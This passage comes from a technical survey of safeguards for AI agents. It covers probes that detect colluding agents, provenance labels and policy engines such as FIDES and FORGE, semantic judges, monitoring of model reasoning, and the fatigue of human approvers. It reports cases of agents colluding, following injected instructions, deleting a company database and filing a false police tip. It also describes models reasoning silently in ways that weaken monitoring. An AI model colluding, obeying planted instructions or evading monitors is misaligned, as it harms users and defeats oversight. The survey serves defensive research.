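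The detection methods did worse on six other unfamiliar types of scheme, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding runs. Suppose a company checks 10,000 groups of agents and 10 are colluding. At these rates, it would catch about four of the ten and receive about 100 false alarms.

The researchers had told the agents in all of these runs to collude. They also tried the probes on pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work without being told to collude. A software bug kept the agents from sending enough information to check the work properly, but they sometimes approved it anyway. Three of the five methods performed at chance, and the best scored 0.73. The agents' written explanations showed coordination in only 2 of 229 cases labelled as collusion. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents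 colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

The transfer is probably weak because, as Mohsin and Rahman suggest, the probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. They added agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe built with the NARCBench method did not distinguish these agents from colluders, scoring 0.46. Another probe, trained to treat refusers as honest, separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

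The researchers then trained a probe on agents that all had the same prompt and chose for themselves whether to join the collusion. The probe still scored 0.73 after the instruction was removed, so the agents' internal activity seems to contain some trace of the decision. When used as a monitor with the instruction in place, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Reading the public discussion was not a good alternative, because in 57% of attempts no colluder openly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote.

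### Why similar behaviour is not proof

Suppose twenty companies use pricing agents built on the same model, and the cost of paper rises. All twenty agents may raise their prices that morning without any coordination. If the shared response to costs has a standard deviation of $10, and each agent adds independent variation with a standard deviation of $5, the correlation between any two prices is

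10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

An investigator can adjust for costs, but copies of one model may also share unmeasured tendencies and errors that could make their prices move together. A high correlation is therefore only a reason to investigate. A low correlation doesn't rule out collusion, because two colluding sellers that hold their prices constant show no correlation when there is no variation to compare.

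A better test is to change one agent's behaviour and observe how the other responds. Rose and colleagues would ideally count a case as collusion only if removing a message would have prevented the harmful action. In practice they require only observed communication followed by harmful action, because an investigator can't always rerun the agents without the message.

The forced price cut in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues is a test of this kind for tacit coordination. Competing sellers also match each other's price cuts, so an initial response isn't enough to show coordination. A return to a high price after a short period of retaliation is better evidence. Running the test requires copies of both sellers' agents, which a regulator might be able to obtain but one seller normally couldn't.

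### Agreement and parallel conduct in competition law

Whether companies have broken competition law generally depends on whether they coordinated, not on how high their prices are. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Under both, a company may watch its competitors' public prices and independently adjust its own, even if the prices end up the same. Calvano and colleagues therefore saw tacit collusion by algorithms as a challenge to a policy that typically targets explicit agreements. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues, 2020) proposed a policy change to address it.

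Recent legal changes mostly concern software that several competitors share. In August 2025, a US appeals court held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. That November, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would bar its rent-recommendation software from using competing landlords' nonpublic data to set current rents. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also lets plaintiffs bring a case without first alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action.

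None of these measures makes it illegal for separate agents to arrive at high prices independently. But a company can't escape responsibility for an agreement by blaming its software. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that companies need to understand how their pricing technology works.

An execution guard can help enforce rules about data, such as by blocking a pricing agent's access to competitors' nonpublic prices, but it can't establish that the agent chose its price independently. Competing companies also can't safely use a shared ledger like the one that worked for the twenty payment agents, because sharing planned prices could itself be unlawful coordination.

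## Tracking where data came from and judging what actions mean

Many of the guards described so far failed because they lacked a fact, such as who had written an instruction or whether an accusation was fair. A company can supply some of these facts by tracking provenance, or where each piece of data came from, and basing fixed rules on it. These rules give repeatable verdicts but can't assess what an action means. For that, the company can add a semantic judge, which reads an action and estimates whether it is harmful or whether it fits the task, though it makes mistakes.

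### Labels on the payment to Harrow

The guard allowed the $850 payment to the fraudster because it had no record that Harrow Paper's new bank account came from an email. Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning set out for conventional computer systems in 1976, can provide that record. A program attaches a label to every piece of data. The simplest labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted). Anything that a model or tool derives from several inputs is trusted only if all of them are:

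T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

A rule for payments could then be

allow pay(account, amount) only if the label of the account is T.

In the Harrow case, the labels would work as follows:

1. On Monday, the mail tool returns the email with the label U, because anyone can write to the company.
2. The agent reads the email and asks to update Harrow's record. The new account number carries the label U.
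3. The supplier database stores the number together with its label.
4. On Thursday, the guard looks up the account, finds the label U and blocks the payment.

The third step is easy to overlook, but if the database stores the number without its label, the number will look trusted on Thursday because it comes from the company's own records. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a formal model in which a tool passes its label on to everything it writes.

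If Harrow really had changed banks and announced it by email, the new number would also carry the label U, so the label can't distinguish a real change from fraud and an employee would still have to telephone. In this framework the call is an endorsement, in which a trusted person changes a label from U to T. The earlier rule blocked payments after any change of account, while the label rule allows them if the change came from a trusted source, such as a form that an employee had already checked.

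Costa and colleagues label both the decision to make a call and the call's arguments. Once a model has read untrusted text, its later decisions carry the label U, because the text may have influenced them. Their strict rule allows a consequential action only if the decision and all the arguments are trusted. This stops an injected instruction however an attacker words it. But every invoice is an outside document, so the accounts-payable agent could not make any payments after reading one.

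Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read each piece of data. When data is combined, only those allowed to read every piece may read the result. Suppose Harrow's quote is open to {company, Harrow} and a competitor's quote to {company, competitor}. A comparison of the two is then open only to {company}, and the guard blocks any email that would send it to either supplier. Because the label depends on what the model read, not what it wrote, the guard also stops an agent from sending out a price hidden in its choice of words. It doesn't stop outsiders from inferring secrets from whether or when the agent acts. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this would essentially mean blocking every outside action after the agent reads a secret.

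### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, describes the design. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, stores each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks every tool call against a policy.

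The plan for a request to pay Harrow's latest invoice might be to read the invoice, extract the amount, look up the account and pay. Text in the invoice could change the amount, but it could not add a step that emails competitors' prices to Harrow.

CaMeL's design makes agents less flexible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, which rules out requests such as "do whatever this email asks". *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) adds that the plans cannot define their own functions, that CaMeL needs its own interpreter, and that a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some Python features make the plans hard to analyse before they run.

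FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the planning model more choice. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also read the contents, but its later decisions then carry the label U. A third option is to ask a quarantined model a question about the data and restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer even for a consequential action because the untrusted text can influence only one bit, though that bit can still matter a great deal if the question is whether to pay.

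Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without the checks still allowed 21, because its planner could read the hidden data and then act on it. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. A stricter planner that could never read the hidden data allowed none even without checks, but it completed fewer harmless tasks than FIDES. The table shows how many harmless tasks the ordinary agent and FIDES completed without attacks.

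| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

In many of the failures, the policy worked as designed. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works. If all outside files carry the label U, the guard cannot distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from an attacker's demand. Other failures came from the model confusing variables or reading untrusted data unnecessarily, and a better model made fewer of these mistakes. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

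Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of these checks, because an agent without them usually has to ask a person before every consequential action. They counted the approvals agents needed across all completed AgentDojo tasks. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48, the same agent with labels needed 32, and FIDES needed 19.

Their own system, PRUDENTIA, tells the planner about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals and completed 73% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 76%. PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals partly because of endorsement. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email also contains an injected eleventh job, a careless endorsement covers that job too.

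### FORGE's event graph

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, takes its provenance from the graph of events that it keeps for all agents. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the graph backwards and collects everything that may have influenced it. It then applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One rule blocks an action if

(it sends data outside) and (it depends on untrusted input) and (it depends on secret data).

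Either kind of input is acceptable alone, so the agent can still summarise an outside document for an outside recipient. The rule applies to chains of any length, for example from an email to a note, then to another agent's message, and then to a payment.

In a small test, an agent had to summarise a document that contained an instruction to send secret files to an attacker. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent them in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

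Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to compare FIDES's strict policy with their own provenance policy on AgentDojo. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source, so it can allow an action even after the agent has read untrusted text. In all four configurations below, the software repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

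| Configuration | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model preselects the tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even if FORGE blocks them all. Without those cases, the attack success rates are 0.3% with FIDES's policy and 0.2% with the provenance policy. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

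The 33.2% probably understates what FIDES can do, because the test used AgentDojo's standard agent, which doesn't hide untrusted data in variables. The provenance policy is clearly more practical here, but it still lowers task completion by about 21 percentage points. Compared with preselecting the tools, it prevents roughly three more attacks in every hundred, but task completion is 11 points lower. That may be worthwhile for payments but not for booking meetings.

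The average run took 7.7 seconds with the provenance policy and 5.9 without it. In a separate customer-service test, the check itself took a median of less than one millisecond. Part of the extra time in such tests comes from the agent retrying after a block.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee only that FORGE enforces the written policy, and only if it intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant dependency. An unnecessary link in the dependency graph can make FORGE block an action it should allow, while a missing link means that FORGE checks the rules against an incomplete history.

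### Influence through a language model

A program can precisely track a number as it moves between variables, but not as it passes through a language model. A document given to the model may have no effect on what follows, or it may determine all of it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, stresses that untrusted data can cause unsafe behaviour by influencing an action without appearing in it.

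*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured how well two systems detect untrusted data influencing an agent's actions. In 40 scenarios where the data affected which action the agent took, FIDES detected 17 and NeuroTaint, which also tries to trace influence inside the model's own steps, detected 37. In another 140 scenarios where the data had no effect, FIDES wrongly flagged 94 and NeuroTaint one. NeuroTaint did worse in 14 other harmless cases where several sources covered the same topic. It wrongly flagged all 14, while FIDES flagged nine.

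### Harm from trusted sources

Provenance rules do not stop harm that starts with a trusted source. CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If a dishonest employee enters a false bank account, it is still labeled trusted (T). Kolluri and colleagues also treat malicious instructions in tool descriptions, invented facts and misread tasks as out of scope.

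In the PocketOS deletion, the task, the files and the access token all belonged to the company. A policy that trusted the company's own files would have allowed the agent to delete the database.

In one of FIDES's tests, a user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions, and the planner never read them. The planner saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. Everything it had read was trusted, so the change broke no rule. AgentDojo counted the task as a success, but a large rent payment would have led to the same decision.

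The false tip to the Philadelphia police falls between the two categories. The model made up the text, but it had just read an outside webpage. FIDES's strict policy would therefore have blocked the tip, along with every other form the model tried to submit after reading a page. To block only the false tip, the guard would have to assess the text's content.

### Scores and thresholds

A semantic judge typically gives each action a score, and the guard blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false-block rate.

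| Score | Share of harmless actions | Share of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 10% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 60% |

Blocking only high-scoring actions gives a false-block rate of 10% and a miss rate of 40%. Blocking medium-scoring actions as well raises the false-block rate to 30% and lowers the miss rate to 10%. To bring the miss rate down to 5%, the guard also has to block half of the low-scoring actions at random, which raises the false-block rate to 65%.

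No choice of threshold avoids this problem. The guard acts only on the score, so by the observation limit it cannot separate harmful actions from harmless ones with the same score. The company needs a score that separates the two groups better, which means giving the judge more information or using a judge that makes better use of it.

Researchers often summarise a judge by its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rose and colleagues used this measure for their collusion probes. The invented judge has a good-sounding AUC of about 0.85, even though it blocks 65% of harmless actions at a 5% miss rate. Ray therefore recommends setting targets for both error rates rather than for the AUC.

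### Ray's tests of judges

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. The judges included open and closed models and some specialised guard models. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. The judges read single sentences without a user's request or a history, so they might do better with the context that a working guard can provide.

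Ray then set each judge's threshold with conformal risk control, which keeps the expected miss rate below a target if future harmful actions resemble the calibration examples. For a target of 5%, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything.

That result is weaker evidence about the judges than it seems. With n harmful examples, the standard method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Ray split the 35 harmful instructions into halves, which left at most 18 for calibration and a limit of 1/19, or 5.3%. To guarantee a lower rate, even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a judge with an AUC of 0.813, missed 1% of harmful instructions and blocked 78% of harmless ones. The small sample mattered here too, because the method allowed no misses among the 18. A company that wants a useful guarantee probably needs hundreds of harmful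 examples from its own kind of work.

In another experiment, Ray placed judges in front of a working agent. The agent and both judges were small models. The agent had 7 billion parameters, and the judges had 3 or 7 billion. Ray ran each configuration on 949 attacked tasks.

| Judge | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
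| 3 billion parameters | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks because it blocked most actions. If each attack needed one call and the agent never retried, blocking 78% of calls at random would have left about ten successful attacks. The judge did better than that, but not by much. The larger judge's improvement could be due to chance.

Ray also compared the same 389 tasks with and without each judge. The smaller judge stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. The larger judge stopped 29, and 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the new successes to the agent behaving differently after a block. A guard can reduce this problem by keeping track of its earlier scores and decisions. In a simple two-step model that Ray solved exactly, such a guard had about half the cost of a fixed-threshold guard at the same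 level of risk.

Provenance can help both judges and fixed rules. A 7-billion-parameter model ranked 97% of Ray's matched pairs correctly using only the source of the instruction, but a 3-billion-parameter model ranked only 56% correctly, close to chance. The 97% doesn't translate directly into a low miss rate, because ranking two versions of one action is easier than finding one threshold that works for all actions.

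### Frontier models as judges

Larger models can do much better on isolated decisions. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all leading models in late 2025, as judges. Each judge received a user's request, the current state of the screen and the agent's next action, and had to decide whether the action was allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. People had labelled all 324 actions.

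Gemini was right 79.9% of the time, GPT 63.3% and Claude 60.2%. Some of Gemini's errors only confused unrelated actions with unsafe ones, and a guard would block both. Gemini's published precision and F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found) imply that it wrongly blocked about 3 of the 80 allowed actions (about 4%) and let through about 24 of the other 244 (about 10%).

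Gemini did worse than its average on the 58 actions from tasks with a hidden risk, such as a request to clear YouTube history on a computer whose browser also held other history. It was right only half the time on these actions, while answering "allowed" every time would have scored 53%.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then let an agent attempt 45 tasks of this kind, each with a safe way to finish. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini as judge, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the judge stopped the other two. The judge turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

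A judge's results may not carry over to new situations either. DeAction, a guard built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 84% accuracy on its developers' own benchmark but only 58% on OSGuard. Newer models may be better judges, but they would need testing on complete tasks, since Gemini's good results on single actions made little difference there.

The researchers detected unsafe runs with ordinary programs that checked files, permissions and settings afterwards. A fixed rule could have prevented many of these failures if someone had known what to protect. For example, a guard could block the deletion of any history entry outside youtube.com. The judge's potential advantage is that nobody has to write that rule in advance.

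### Telling the judge what the agent is for

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the agent's job. A security agent may need to analyse a malicious email that a travel agent should ignore. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, November 2026), gave a judge an "intent profile" for each agent. A language model writes the profile from the organisation's policies, the role description and the agent's configuration. The profile lists the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must not do.

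The researchers generated 887 test cases for 35 invented agents. The judge had to sort each case into one of four classes: a legitimate request, an innocent request outside the agent's job, a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent, or an attack. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes.

| Information the judge received | Average F1 | F1 for innocent requests outside the job |
|---|---|---|
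| The interaction only | 43% | 2% |
| Interaction and original documents | 45% | 8% |
| Interaction and profile | 79% | 76% |

Every fact about the agent in the profile was already in the documents, so by the observation limit the profile cannot help the best possible judge. The 34-point gain shows how far a real judge can fall short of that ideal, since this one used the same information poorly until another model organised it. The gain may differ elsewhere because language models wrote the policies and the test cases, though a manual check of 100 cases found 98 correct labels.

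Copty and colleagues also tested the profile on more than 10,000 completed AgentDojo runs, where a program had determined whether each attack succeeded. The judge with the profile had an AUC of 0.949, and AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, had 0.909. At a fixed threshold, however, AlignmentCheck did better overall. It caught 91% of successful attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The profile-based judge caught 93%, but only 76% of its alarms were correct. It detected about 50 more attacks than AlignmentCheck but raised roughly 700 false alarms, compared with AlignmentCheck's 100. A better threshold might remove much of this difference.

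These judges read the whole run after it had finished, so in this form they could report a fraudulent payment but not stop it. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, too few to establish how often the judge would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

A profile describes what the organisation wants from an agent, not what a particular user has asked for. If a mail agent's job includes deleting messages, the profile permits it to delete emails even when the user only wanted suggestions about them. AlignmentCheck is more suitable there because it compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request. Neither the profile nor AlignmentCheck would have stopped the payment to Harrow's false account.

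A company can also turn a purpose into fixed rules for a single session. Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate this in *Permission isn't purpose* with Databricks' agent software Omnigent. In their example, an agent checks the quality of a customer table that contains a note with instructions to give an outsider access. The agent has a tool for granting access because other jobs need it. For this session, a person has approved a policy that allows reading the table, requires consent for updating a dashboard and denies everything else, so the guard blocks the grant. The check is fast and predictable because no judge has to assess the call. However, this is a single demonstration by the vendor, without measured error rates, and Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that the policy doesn't control what information passes through permitted actions.

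### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor can also look for a harmful aim before a model acts on it, by reading the model's written reasoning or its internal activations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects such monitoring to remain important, but its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take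 about six minutes. Activations might still reveal this reasoning, but only to a company with access to the model's internals. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

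## Delay, undo, human approval and the combining of layers

Judges and provenance rules are meant to detect harm before it happens. A company can also limit the damage from undetected harmful actions by delaying them, making them reversible or checking the results afterwards.

### A 24-hour hold on the payment to Harrow

A holding period delays an approved action so that someone can cancel it. A guard can easily enforce one, for example by releasing a payment only if 24 hours have passed since the request and nobody has objected.

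In the Harrow Paper case, the $850 payment to the fraudster passes every check on Thursday morning. A 24-hour hold keeps the money in the company's account until Friday morning, but this helps only if somebody discovers the fraud before then. Everyone at the company believes the new account is genuine, and Harrow won't miss the money until the invoice is overdue.

The company can have an ordinary program notify Harrow, at the address on record before the change, that a payment to a new account is pending. If 60% of suppliers would object within a day, the hold stops 60% of such frauds. Sending the notice on Monday, when the account changes, would give Harrow four days to object instead of one.

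The hold takes less staff time than the telephone call described earlier, but it is weaker. If Harrow doesn't answer, the hold lets the payment through, while the rule requiring a confirmed account keeps blocking it.

The hold also has to work with the other checks. The finance system's token expires after an hour, so the guard must mark it as used when the hold begins. The guard must also reserve the $850 and return it to the budget if someone cancels the payment. The company can delay only payments to changed accounts, which were 20 of every 1,000 honest invoices in the earlier example.

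### Harms that cannot be undone

| Harm | After the action takes effect |
|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | The bank may recover the money if the fraudster hasn't moved it |
| Deleted database | A copy restores everything except recent changes |
| False tip to the police | A correction can't return the time a detective has spent on it |
| Article attacking a maintainer | The operator can delete the page, but people have read and copied it |
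| Competitor's price sent to a supplier | The supplier still knows the price |

A leaked password is a partial exception, since replacing it makes the leaked one useless. For the last three harms in the table, a hold helps only if someone reads the text before release and recognises the problem, which makes the hold a form of human approval with a deadline.

Undo works best for data under the company's own control. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system for personal agents that copies a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it. The system stores the copies where the agent can't change them and, by default, keeps up to 100 of them for up to 30 days. It can't reverse a sent email, a published message or a request to an outside service. Local copies would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the hosting company would have had to provide the undo.

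### Staged execution

A guard can also replace a risky action with a harmless first stage. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions by fixed questions: whether they move money and how much, whether they commit an outside party, whether they change stored data, and whether that change can be undone. The guard gives each risky action a price and performs it only if the price fits within the remaining risk budget. Otherwise, it performs a safer action instead.

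| Kind of action | Safer action |
|---|---|
| Reversible change to data | Work out the change and record it without applying it |
| Destruction of data | Log the proposed deletion |
| Payment above a cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outside party | Pass it to a person and pause the agent |

Outside commitments take priority over the other classes because the company can't reverse them alone, whatever its budget. If PocketOS had routed its deletion through such a guard when too little budget remained, the agent would have produced a log entry instead of an outage.

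Reads, additions to data and payments below the cap run immediately. If the cap is $1,000, the $850 payment to Harrow's false account runs without delay. Staging by amount therefore has the same weakness as a ceiling, and the company would need a separate class for payments to changed accounts.

### Reconciliation and narrower permissions

Reconciliation compares the guard's records with an independent record of what happened. A bank statement lists every payment, so a payment that appears only on the statement reveals a route to the bank that bypasses the guard. The statement can also show whether a payment that timed out went through.

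Comparing the company's ledger with its bank statement would not reveal the Harrow fraud, because both show $850 going to the new account. Harrow's own statement would reveal it, because it lists the invoice as unpaid. The comparison needs a record that doesn't depend on the same false belief.

Reconciliation finds losses only after they occur, but combined with a ceiling it can limit them. With a daily ceiling of $5,000, a problem that reconciliation detects can cost at most $5,000 if the company reconciles every day, and $105,000 if it reconciles every 21 working days.

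Narrower permissions prevent some losses. The accounts-payable agent could pay the fraudster only because it could also edit supplier records. If only an employee can change bank details, Monday's email has no effect on Thursday's payment unless it fools the employee too.

Parallax, Fokou's system, also narrows permissions over time by giving the agent only the groups of tools it has loaded for the current task. The main agent chooses which groups to load, so this seems a weak limit if an attacker controls that agent. Helper agents get a fixed set of tools and can't load more.

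### People supervising an agent through 18 actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Yan tested how well people without software backgrounds supervise an agent. The 113 participants followed a simulated day in which an assistant handled email, an airport trip and travel plans. The tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

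One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Method | People | Overreach allowed | Prompts per person | Time per person |
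|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 40% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Review by a model | 44 | 46% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 60% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The first two groups let 94% and 97% of the required actions run. The model had passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so every miss in the second group was a human decision. The 20-point difference between user-written rules and approval of every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from model review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

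The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. The "never" rules blocked 31, and the "allow" rules let 15 run. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, but just 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants nevertheless reported feeling in control under all three methods.

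Some approvals may reflect what people wanted. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. But in 24 of the 56 cases where participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take that kind of action, they still approved it.

The study used one short day with no real money at stake. Yan also recruited some people directly into the rules group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. More specific rules, such as "never publish my location", might work better than these four broad categories.

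### What the approver can see

An approver who sees only the next step has little more information than the guard. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look normal.

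The researchers showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

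More information clearly helped. Stating the combined effect may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no improvement. When the violation depended on links across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

The facts came from a recorder that does not use the agent's own account of its actions. In a separate test without human reviewers, a monitor using such records detected 89% of violations. When it acted as a guard for one agent, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

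### Approval fatigue

People also pay less attention as prompts accumulate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. To test this, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

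An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier works. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

Players did better in a browser game that Wauters (2026) describes in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three. The tasks and people differ, but the contrast is consistent with people watching less closely when threats are rare.

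Many users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

Fewer and clearer prompts could help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI also erodes the skills that supervision requires, a problem that fewer prompts would not solve.

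### How the errors of two layers combine

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and either one can block. Harm gets through only when both miss it. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and r is the correlation between the two layers' misses, then

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With both rates at 10%, this is 1% + 9% × r.

| Relation between the errors | r | Joint miss rate |
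|---|---|---|
| Never miss the same action | −0.11 | 0% |
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Partly related | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Always miss the same actions | 1 | 10% |

In Anthropic's counts, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Both missed the same 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%; independent errors would have given 9.5%. Adding a person to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The errors were only slightly related, so the gain was small mainly because the testers caught so few of the commands.

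Layers tend to fail together when they read the same view. Any combination of layers is also a guard, and its view is everything its layers read. If they all read the same record, that record's observation limit applies to the combination. Using ten judges may average out their random mistakes, but it can't help them distinguish two cases with identical records.

In the Harrow case, a manager who reads the same screen would probably approve the payment, as the fixed checks do. The telephone call adds protection because it provides a fact that isn't available to the other layers.

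Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes layers that are deliberately given different inputs. One scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent. Another, a judge, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so a malicious webpage can't influence it directly and neither can the agent's explanations. But this input also doesn't show whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

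### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the judge catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 105 for each harmful one it catches.

If a person spends 30 seconds on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours. The evidence on fatigue suggests the reviewer would also approve many of the 95 real cases. Catching every harmful action would still leave 100 false alarms for each true one, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 11.

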